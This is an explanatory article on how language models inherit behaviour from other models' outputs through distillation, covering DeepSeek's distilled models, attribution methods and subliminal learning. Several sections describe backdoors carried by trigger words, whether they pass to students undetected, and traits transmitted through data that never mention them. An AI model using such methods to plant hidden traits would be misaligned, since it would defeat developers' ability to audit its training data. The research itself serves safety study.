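# Descent through synthetic training data: how a model inherits from another model's outputs

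## What does it mean for one model to descend from another through its outputs?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train these models on large collections of text, some of which now comes from other language models. A developer can put several hundred thousand questions to an existing model and train a new model on the answers. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names two cases. The developers of OLMo 2 used responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the developers of SARDI-Dream-7B used responses from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. After such training, the new model may lay out its reasoning, phrase its answers or make mistakes much as the older model does, although nobody copied any part of the older model into it. The question here is when this makes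 the new model a descendant of the older one, and how anyone could tell.

### Weights, training and two kinds of descent

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes some desired output a little more probable. Every stage of training begins from starting weights, which are random numbers if the developer builds a model from scratch and otherwise come from an existing model. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested three checkpoints from the development of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that the share of hard programming problems solved rose from 23% at the earliest checkpoint to 34% in the finished model.

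Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the usual form, the model learns to predict each token of an answer that the developer supplies. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A table of weights W becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin tables with far fewer numbers than W. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

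A model descends from another through weights if its training started from some or all of the other's weights. It descends through data if its developers trained it on the other's outputs and it would behave differently if they hadn't. Without that last condition, the term would cover every model whose training data happened to include a few machine-written sentences.

### Three forms of distillation

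Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A hypothetical example helps compare the forms of distillation. Given the text "The capital of Australia is", the teacher assigns a 90% probability to "Canberra" as the next token, 8% to "Sydney" and the rest to other tokens.

In the simplest form, the developer has the teacher write an answer, most likely "Canberra", and fine-tunes the student to predict it. Researchers call the answer a hard label because it gives the student one token and no information about the alternatives. The method needs only text, so it works through a commercial chat service and between models that differ in size, design and vocabulary.

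A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can use them as soft labels instead. Write q(a) for the teacher's probability of token a after a given text, and p(a) for the student's. The student then minimises −Σ q(a) log p(a), summed over the whole vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, split this sum into the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)], which measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only when they agree. Minimising the sum therefore pulls the student's whole distribution towards the teacher's, and the student learns that "Sydney" was the runner-up. This method requires the two vocabularies to correspond. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, applied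 it to models from different families by counting only the tokens on which both vocabularies agree.

A student trained on text from its teacher or another source learns to continue text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from research on imitation, in which an error of size ε at each step can lead to a total error that grows as εT² over T steps, because one mistake leads the learner into situations its examples never covered.

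In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. In Tang and colleagues' version, the student received the first 64 tokens of a document and wrote a continuation. The teacher, whose weights were frozen, computed next-token probabilities at every position of that continuation, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Scoring the full vocabulary takes a lot of computation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two variants that need less. One compares the models on a short list of tokens, and the other, which is the most common, scores only the token the student wrote. Suppose the student writes "Sydney", to which it gave 50% and the teacher gives 8%. The score is log(0.08/0.50), about −1.8, and because it is negative, training makes "Sydney" less probable next time. Song and Zheng point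 out a limit of this method, which is that the score doesn't tell the student that the right word was "Canberra". When the teacher's probabilities aren't available, its corrections, critiques or preferences can guide the student's drafts instead, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026).

In on-policy distillation, the teacher sometimes supplies only scores. The training text then contains none of the teacher's words, so an investigator could search all of it and find no trace of a teacher that influenced every update. The term "outputs" therefore has to cover probabilities and scores as well as text.

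### A model with two parents

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good example because its developers documented both its starting weights and its training text. The weights came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model of about seven billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The text is a set of 804,745 examples that DeepSeek produced while building DeepSeek-R1. Nearly half are mathematics problems and about a quarter are programming tasks. The average example is more than 5,000 tokens long, since most contain a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen model on this set for two to three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, and did not use any of R1's 671 billion weights in the new model.

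DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has two parents. It started from the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and was fine-tuned on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's model card uses "derived" only for the model's relationship to Qwen and describes R1's contribution as fine-tuning data. This distinction is relevant to how developers should record a model's ancestry.

The 7B model solves 55.5% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, but that score alone doesn't show how much each parent contributed. A better comparison uses the larger Qwen2.5-32B. Guo and colleagues gave one copy more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's text, and it solved 47.0% of the same problems. Another copy, fine-tuned on R1's text, solved 72.6%, so R1's text improved the same starting weights more than reinforcement learning did. However, the two copies differed in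 training method as well as data, so the comparison cannot show whether R1 in particular mattered or whether long worked solutions from any strong teacher would have done as well.

The model's text parent is also harder to identify than its name suggests. About 600,000 of the examples came from a checkpoint saved after R1's first round of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept only those that were correct and readable. The other 200,000 came from the data pipeline of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which wrote some of the reasoning in them. DeepSeek then trained R1 on the same set, so the finished R1 learned from this text rather than producing it. Calling R1 the teacher is a mostly harmless shorthand unless someone needs to know which version passed something on.

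The weight parent has a mixed ancestry of its own. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe how the Alibaba team started from the general Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on a corpus of over a trillion tokens, part of which an earlier mathematics model had written. Following each line back one or two steps gives this:

| Model | Source of its starting weights | Other models that wrote some of its training text |
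|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | A checkpoint of Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B-Instruct |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | An earlier R1 checkpoint; DeepSeek-V3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same R1 checkpoint; DeepSeek-V3 |

Every row has an entry in both columns. A family tree drawn from the middle column alone would place the distilled model among Alibaba's models and show no connection to DeepSeek. Even together, the two columns leave out models that influenced what a later model learned without writing any of its training text. For example, the Alibaba team used a small model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, to grade candidate documents for Qwen2-Math and favoured those with high grades.

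### Two meanings of "without shared weights"

A claim that a trait passed from teacher to student "without shared weights" can mean that no weights were copied from the teacher to the student. It can also have the stronger meaning that the two models have no weights in common, even through an earlier ancestor. Both are true of DeepSeek-R1 and its Qwen student, because DeepSeek copied no weights between them and their base models came from different companies.

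The readings differ on R1's own training. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning, and the resulting checkpoint wrote the 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-V3-Base on those examples. The model trained on the examples took no weights from the checkpoint that wrote them, but both started from the same base model and had most of their training in common.

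Having weights "in common" can mean having identical weights or only having started from the same ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so two models with the same starting weights may end up with none that match. With LoRA, the frozen weights stay identical. Common origin also comes in degrees, and Tang and colleagues tested several. Some of their teacher and student pairs were copies of one trained model. Others started from the same random weights but were trained on their text in a different order. Still others differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training text, or in size and design.

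The distinction matters because a common origin can change what a student picks up from a teacher's outputs. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. Tang and colleagues found by far the largest effects when teacher and student were copies of the same model, but they also found smaller effects between models with no common origin. An experiment on two copies of one model is therefore weak evidence of what a Qwen model would pick up from R1.

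### Training, inheritance and resemblance

People often conflate three claims about a pair of models, but each needs its own evidence: that the student trained on the teacher's outputs, that a given trait of the student came from those outputs, and that the two models resemble each other.

The best evidence of whether a student trained on a teacher's outputs is a record, such as the dataset, the training logs, or a developer's statement of the kind DeepSeek published. For on-policy distillation, the record would have to include the queries to the teacher, since the text alone does not reveal them. Without records, an investigator must work backwards from the released model. Jang and colleagues write the student's history as a chain, S⁰ → S¹ → … → Sᴸ, in which the step from S⁰ to S¹ is the fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and later steps are whatever training followed. The investigator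 sees only Sᴸ and tries to name the teacher at the first step. Their test may also abstain, which they say means only that the evidence supports no candidate. One of the candidates may still have been the teacher.

Proving that a student model trained on another model's outputs does not show what it learned from them. DeepSeek says that it put no synthetic data into the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the crawled web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. This establishes that DeepSeek-V3-Base was exposed to those answers, but not that any of its behaviour would have been absent without those pages, so it is not enough by itself to establish descent through data.

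To show that a trait came from the teacher, an investigator needs a control student that lacked only that influence. In one experiment, Tang and colleagues gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on them. They trained a control student with the same settings on numbers from the base model, which lacked the preference. They measured transfer as the increase in the first student's probability of naming the animal over the control's. Longer training could strengthen the preference and also made the student worse at ordinary language, but the control students deteriorated in a similar way without acquiring the preference. Had the researchers only compared the student before and after training, they would have attributed both changes to the teacher's preference. For the control in their on-policy experiments, they used a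 placebo teacher, fine-tuned on documents that never mention animals.

A matching control for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would be a second copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the same problems for the same number of passes, with equally long solutions from a different source. Comparing the distilled model with the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a weaker test, because almost any further training on mathematics would change how the model answers.

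Resemblance between two models is the easiest claim to establish, but it supports the fewest conclusions. Establishing it takes both models' answers to a set of questions and some idea of how alike unrelated models are. Jang and colleagues warn that a candidate teacher may look close to a student merely because its text is close to every model's, so they judge each distance against the distances among the candidates. Even an unusually close resemblance may come from a shared source. Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B* started from a variant of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adjusted to handle longer texts, and its developers trained it on 350,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. It ought to closely resemble DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model, since both have the same weight parent and the same nominal teacher, but neither taught the other.

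## Which traits pass through ordinary generated data, and which stay behind?

A student learns from the text its developers give it, which may differ a lot from what the teacher usually writes. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 40,000 reasoning traces from Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Each trace explained how a set of molecules reacts to form a product. They then counted phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", which mark where a model backtracks. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B backtracked in every trace it wrote. Only 11% of the Kimi K3 traces contained such a phrase, and after fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B backtracked in 13% of its own.

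This is good evidence that style passes through text, because the student started at the opposite extreme and ended close to its training data. But the style may not be typical of Kimi K3. The researchers asked for short traces in a fixed format and included the correct product in the prompt, which left little to reconsider.

Training on one teacher's text can also make unrelated models sound alike. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a classifier to tell the responses of Llama 3.1 8B from those of Gemma 2 9B, and it was right 96.5% of the time. After they fine-tuned both models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a new classifier was right 59.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

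### Answers and knowledge

The chemistry student's accuracy also rose, from 1.2% to 31.0% of 5,000 test reactions, but only part of that gain came from Kimi K3. K3 wrote the explanations in the training examples, but every example ended with the product recorded in a reaction database, whatever K3 would have predicted. Without the product in its prompt, K3 gets 57.4% of the test reactions right. When the database omits the reagent that drives a reaction, K3 typically concludes that nothing happens. The trained student beat K3 by wide margins on three classes of reaction where such omissions are common, and it learned those answers from the database.

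In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. They then had it answer 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public dataset, and fine-tuned a smaller student model, Qwen3-0.6B, on the answers. The student's score on unseen ARC questions rose from 50.0% to 57.3%. A control student, trained on answers from a teacher that had not been fine-tuned on the science questions, scored 49.2%.

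With the same design, the student gained five points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and gained nothing when the teacher was unmodified. This result is weaker because five points is only about ten of the test's 198 questions, and the researchers ran most of their experiments once. The GPQA teacher had also trained on the test questions themselves. The student saw none of them, so a developer could search the student's training data for leaked test questions and find nothing. In both tests the student picked up only a small part of what the teacher knew, since the ARC teacher scored 80.6% and the GPQA teacher 56.6%.

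### Refusals

DeepSeek-R1 avoids many questions about Chinese politics, but the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on its text mostly answer them. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts to which R1 gives a refusal or a stock reply favourable to China. It left out prompts that any of three American models treated as unsafe, so ordinary safety training would not explain the refusals. The six distilled models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of these prompts.

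This is probably because DeepSeek's training set was mostly mathematics and programming and contained very few such replies. To find out how many would be enough to pass on the censorship, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. With 30 of these replies, the student censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% when all ten used the same fixed refusal instead of R1's own words. The student also began to censor its answers on other sensitive topics, while its scores in mathematics and science changed little.

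*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) complicates the finding about the distilled models. It reports refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party in a model it calls "Deepseek-R1-70B". R1 itself is much larger, so this is probably the 70B Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from it. The researchers searched for topics the model refuses but did not measure how often it refuses them, so the two findings may be compatible.

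Refusals do not always pass to the student, even when developers want them to. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers after training on a teacher's safe answers. The researchers attribute this to borderline examples, weaknesses of the teacher that training amplified, and the loss of earlier safety training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. On-policy distillation can be more selective. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, yet the student learned from its safety signal without refusing harmless requests itself.

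### Tracing sentences to the teacher

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, sort a distilled student's sentences by likely origin, which changes in its overall scores do not show. They have the distilled student answer a new question and split the answer into sentences. For each sentence, they compute the probability that the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled student each give it after the same preceding text.

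A long sentence has a tiny probability because it contains many tokens. The researchers therefore take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, exp[(1/n) Σ log pₖ] for a sentence of n tokens, which also lets them roughly compare models with different vocabularies. T, S and D are the results for the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. Two thresholds, α and β, determine the category, and the researchers apply the tests in the order shown here. The values in the last column are invented, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.15.

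| Category | Test | Example (T, S, D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | No two of the three values differ by more than α | 0.92, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Teacher | T exceeds S by more than β | 0.70, 0.30, 0.75 |
| Student | S exceeds T by more than β | 0.35, 0.70, 0.65 |
| Boosted | T and S are within β, but D differs from at least one of them | 0.45, 0.40, 0.80 |

A Teacher sentence is one that the teacher was much more likely to write than the original student, though the student might occasionally have written it too. A Boosted sentence was about equally likely from both, and distillation usually made it more likely. Ten annotators helped set α by marking differences that looked negligible. The researchers chose β, between 0.1 and 0.2, separately for each model and test to minimize overlap between the categories. The exact shares therefore depend somewhat on the method, though they found the same trends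 with other values.

They applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, to a newer 8B model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1, and to LIMO-v2, a 32B Qwen model fine-tuned on only 800 examples from several teachers. Each model answered every AIME 2024 problem 16 times and every GPQA Diamond question eight times. On average, Teacher and Boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the sentences at a given position in the answers. The students therefore did not revert to their earlier behavior on new questions.

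Teacher sentences were especially common near the beginning, where the models analyse the question and plan a solution. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they also predominated after about 4,000 tokens. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could handle texts only up to about that length, so the student had few patterns of its own beyond that point.

In the two smaller models, correct answers contained a higher share of Teacher sentences and fewer Boosted sentences than incorrect ones. Distillation had apparently strengthened some of the original students' unhelpful habits. These are only correlations, but Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they chose, for each training question, the teacher's answer with the most Teacher sentences. Students trained on these answers scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on average than students trained on randomly chosen ones. In the one setting where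 the researchers compared selection rules, this rule also did better than choosing the longest answers.

Any strong reasoning model might assign high probability to the sentences labeled "Teacher". To test this, the researchers took a student trained on R1's text and treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as its teacher instead of R1. Teacher sentences became the rarest category. This suggests that the method detects more than general reasoning skill, but gpt-oss-120b is only one wrong candidate, and a model closely related to R1 would be harder to rule out.

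### False claims about who made a model

Some models give another model's name when a user asks what they are. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) called this "identity confusion". A survey of 102 models, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, found that 38 did it at least once. The highest rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, which called itself ChatGPT in one example, and 39% for Kimi K2.5, which called itself Claude. The wrong answers usually point to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to *STEMMA* (2026).

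Web text could explain why a model claims to be another model, though many people take such a claim as a sign of distillation. Pretraining data now contains many conversations with chatbots, and a model may learn from them that an assistant is usually ChatGPT. *who do llms self identify as* points out that Chinese text by a language model is especially likely to come from DeepSeek. That would explain why Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

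In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used automatically refined prompts to provoke false identity claims and measured how often a model claimed to be another known model. The base versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which have had no training as assistants, scored between 0.16 and 0.29, while the assistant versions scored between 0.00 and 0.08. The researchers conclude that base models show more distillation. A simpler explanation is that base models pick up other models' names from web text and later training teaches them their own. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score of the base models, and its assistant version gave the answers least like GPT-4o's in the study.

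An experiment in *model self identification could be subliminally transferred* gives better evidence that a teacher can cause these claims. The experimenters collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, removed every answer that named a model or a company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest with LoRA. The students often identified as GPT or Claude afterwards. Since the training text contained neither name, the students must have known the names already. The teacher's answers probably had a style that the students associated with one of those names. A false name can therefore come partly from the teacher and partly from the student's pretraining.

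For commercial models, outside reports are stronger evidence than the names. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites an advisory in which US agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that is correct, Claude may be a distant ancestor of the chemistry student in the experiment above.

### Capabilities that stay behind

Some behaviours appear only under conditions that never occur in the student's training data. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Mansurov and colleagues gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger. With the most effective trigger, a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", the teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time. Students trained on their answers to the Dolly questions refused 1.1% of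 triggered requests on average, about as often as the untouched base models.

When the students learned from the teachers' probabilities for the same questions, the average rose to 57.5%. An ordinary written answer looks the same with or without a backdoor, but the probabilities show how close the teacher came to refusing. This extra information may matter most when parts of a trigger occur in ordinary questions, which would explain why common words worked better than rare ones. The students' refusals were worded differently and never reproduced the teacher's fixed sentence, so a search for that sentence would have missed the backdoor.

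Even a student trained to match its teacher's probabilities does not inherit everything. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on the English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's probabilities, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to behave almost exactly like the teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned the teacher and both students on Korean, the student that had started from the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the teacher, which had never seen Korean.

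The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference came from their starting weights. Training on outputs changes the weights only enough to match those outputs. A model already trained on Korean can match an English-only teacher by no longer using Korean, and much of what it learned can remain in its weights. A model that starts with random weights has no knowledge of Korean to keep, and this teacher's outputs could not supply it.

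The researchers next used teachers that knew Korean but had been trained to suppress it. One method trained the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens whenever the text was Korean. A few steps of fine-tuning restored these teachers' Korean. Students distilled from them, starting with fresh weights, recovered it far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The results were similar when the suppressed skill was multiplication and division. The weakest arithmetic result came from a teacher that still solved 6.8% of those problems and had lost some of its skill at addition and subtraction.

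Weights can also be copied to varying degrees. In a further experiment, the researchers shrank the suppressed model's weights, mixed in random noise, and repaired the damaged copy by distillation. More noise made the suppressed skill harder to recover but required more computation.

These models had only about 100 million weights, and the skills were easy to separate from the rest of the training data. Subliminal learning can also carry some traits through text that never shows them, so a trait's absence from a teacher's outputs does not guarantee that it stays behind. Most distilled models also start from pretrained weights, which may already contain the capability.

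### Ruling out a trait that was already there

A student model that shares a trait with its teacher may have had it before training on the teacher's outputs. The basic check is the untouched-base control, which runs the same test on the base model, the student's weights before that training. If the base model shows the trait as strongly as the student does, distillation did not add it. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), for example, compared each of the six distilled DeepSeek models with its own base across 31 categories of risk.

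The comparison is fair only if the base model can express the trait. Qwen3-8B scored 1.2% on chemical reactions, but it may have known the chemistry and failed to write its answers in the required format. Aneesh and colleagues therefore added worked examples to the prompt. With these, 89% of its finished answers were in the right format, but accuracy stayed at 1% to 2%, so the model did lack the skill.

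Even a clear difference between a student and its base may not come from the teacher. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on human text can remove a model's safeguards just as synthetic text can, so a student that refuses less than its base may not have learned this from a permissive teacher. In one of Mansurov and colleagues' experiments, a student trained only on numbers gained 3.5 points on GPQA over its base. The control student, whose teacher had not seen the GPQA questions, gained 2.0 points, which leaves 1.5 points to attribute to the other teacher's knowledge of the questions.

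The base may also have learned from the same teacher at an earlier stage. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. A trait inherited this way would appear in both the base and the student, so the control would wrongly indicate that it didn't come from the teacher. The surest protection is a base model older than the teacher. Qwen2.5-Math-7B meets that condition for R1, because Alibaba released it in 2024, before R1 existed.

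## Can a trait pass through data that never mentions it?

Mansurov and colleagues trained students on ordinary answers from backdoored teachers. The backdoor left no visible trace in those answers, and the students did not pick it up. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the opposite result. A model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues named the effect subliminal learning. Several groups have since repeated the experiment, but they disagree about what carries the preference and whether the two models need a common origin.

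### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure in detail:

1. The experimenters give a chat model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. It tells the model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few three-digit numbers and ask it to continue the list.
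3. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and collect 10,000 valid ones.
4. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the number prompts and the teacher's answers. The student never sees the system prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, sample 100 answers to each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

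The experimenters also ask the untouched model the same questions, and some groups add control students. For example, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) includes students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They also found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect can be large. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Qwen student that named cats in 87% of its answers after training on 25,800 lists.

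The preference also appears when students aren't asked about it directly. Feng and colleagues gave their students everyday requests, such as telling a short story, and counted how often the teacher's animal came up. Many students that answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal still mentioned the teacher's animal in these responses. An investigator who asked only direct questions could miss most of what such a student had acquired.

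### Why the same starting weights would help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, if the teacher and student start with the same weights, then under suitable conditions gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

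A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights θ, and the teacher acquired its preference through a small change δ, so its weights are now θ + δ. For a given input, J is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ. If training minimises half the squared difference, one step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ.

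This step points broadly towards the teacher if its dot product with δ is positive. The dot product is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative and is zero only if the two models already agree on the input. So whenever their outputs differ, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The subject of the input affects only J, so a list of numbers can work as well as a question about cats.

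Suppose the preference raised two of the teacher's weights by 0.1 each, and that on some number prompt the output has slopes of 2 and −1. The teacher's output is then 0.1 higher than the student's. With η = 0.1, the student's first weight rises by 0.02 and its second falls by 0.01. The second weight moves away from the teacher's, but the distance between the two sets of weights shrinks from 0.141 to 0.136. The student gets closer to the teacher without copying its change, so the calculation does not guarantee that the student will start to name cats.

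If the student and teacher start from different weights, their slopes differ, and the gap between their outputs reflects every difference between the two models. There is then no general reason to expect a training step to move the student towards the teacher. A preference might still pass between such models, but this argument would not explain it.

Cloud and colleagues ran a small demonstration that fits the theorem closely, and Feng and colleagues repeated it. The teacher is a network trained to classify handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that its training ignores. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Its training includes no digit images or labels, but it still learns to classify digits.

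The calculation fits the language-model experiment less well. A teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so δ is zero. The calculation applies only if the prompt affects the model much as a small change to its weights would.

### What in the numbers carries the preference?

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed that entangled tokens carry the trait. Two tokens are entangled if raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other, although their meanings are unrelated. Suppose "owl" is entangled with "412". A teacher prompted to love owls would write 412 slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would also give "owl" a higher probability. However, Blank and colleagues report that the preference still passed when Schrodi and colleagues later trained students only on tokens that were not entangled.

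If individual numbers carry the signal, their order should not matter. Tang and colleagues tested this by counting how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then had the unbiased base model write lists and replaced every number with a random draw from those counts, so the new lists matched the teacher's only in number frequencies. In Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, and two of its variants, students trained on these lists acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as students trained on the teacher's real lists. In four OLMo models with about a billion weights, the figure was 5% to 36%.

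Cloud and colleagues had found a different result with GPT-4.1 nano, as had Schrodi and colleagues with Qwen and Gemma. Most of the effect disappeared when they shuffled a teacher's numbers across all of its answers, which keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. Number frequencies therefore seem to carry much of the signal in some small models but little of it in larger chat models.

Schrodi and colleagues attribute the effect to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue the same list differently. After "145, 267", for instance, a teacher that prefers cats might continue with 389, and one that prefers owls with 512. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when the student isn't trained on these positions. This shows where the signal is, but not how a few unusual numbers lead a student to talk about cats.

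Blank and colleagues propose an explanation of that step based on steering vectors. At every token, each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a long list of numbers called the residual stream. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that an experimenter adds to the stream to push the model towards some behaviour. They argue that the system prompt works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generated.

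They run the model on number prompts, both with the cat prompt and with a neutral one, and take the average difference in the residual stream as the teacher's vector. The student's vector is the average change in the residual stream from before fine-tuning to after, with the neutral prompt both times. They compare the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity rose steadily during training but stayed at about 0.1 for control students.

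Similar vectors might still be a side effect, so Blank and colleagues tested whether each vector was sufficient to produce the preference and whether it was necessary:

| Vector | Test of sufficiency | Test of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Steer a model with no cat prompt while it writes the numbers. Its students acquire the preference. | Remove the vector from the prompted teacher while it writes the numbers. Its students acquire almost none of the preference. |
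| Student's | Add the vector to the untouched model. It begins to express the preference. | Reset the student's activity along the vector to that of the untouched model. More than half of the preference disappears. |

The evidence is stronger for the teacher's vector than for the student's. Up to half of the student's preference remained after the last test, although that test changed only one layer of the model.

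Other experiments suggest that the signal is simple. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes students that learned to match only a random selection of the numbers in the teacher's hidden state. Students that matched 500 or more numbers came close to the teacher's level of preference, and the effect largely disappeared only when students matched a single number. Feng and colleagues found that in students trained with small LoRA updates, one or two directions of change in each table of weights carried nearly all the preference.

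The steering account also covers the case the theorem leaves open. Adding a fixed vector to a layer has the same effect as changing a constant term in that layer, so a teacher with a system prompt may behave almost as if its weights had changed. Blank and colleagues found that training on a steered teacher's outputs shifts the student's activations slightly but consistently in the vector's direction. This happened even with random vectors, though the students acquired no recognisable trait from them.

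Blank and colleagues explain why preferences pass so weakly between different models by distinguishing two effects of a vector. A vector for "cat" makes any model more likely to write about cats, but it also shifts probabilities among numbers in ways specific to one model. Only the second effect remains in a filtered list of numbers, and a different model cannot interpret it.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Steering a model with its own vector generally helped it predict number lists it had written under the corresponding prompt. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists, but steering helped the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo-3 predict each other's lists. These tests measure how well one model predicts another's numbers, not whether a student would acquire the preference by training on them.

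The steering account predicts that the traits a model can be steered towards are the ones that transfer, but this has not held up well. Blank and colleagues steered three models towards 16 animals and found that the animals that responded to steering were mostly the ones that students could acquire. In Qwen, neither steering nor transfer worked for rabbits and frogs. Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer of both preferences in the same Qwen model by adjusting the training settings, although they did only one run for each animal and used a different measure, how often the animal was mentioned in everyday answers. Tang and colleagues compared 102 Pythia teachers with a preference for dogs and found that steering predicted transfer well, but it added almost nothing to the prediction once they accounted for the strength of each teacher's preference.

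### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

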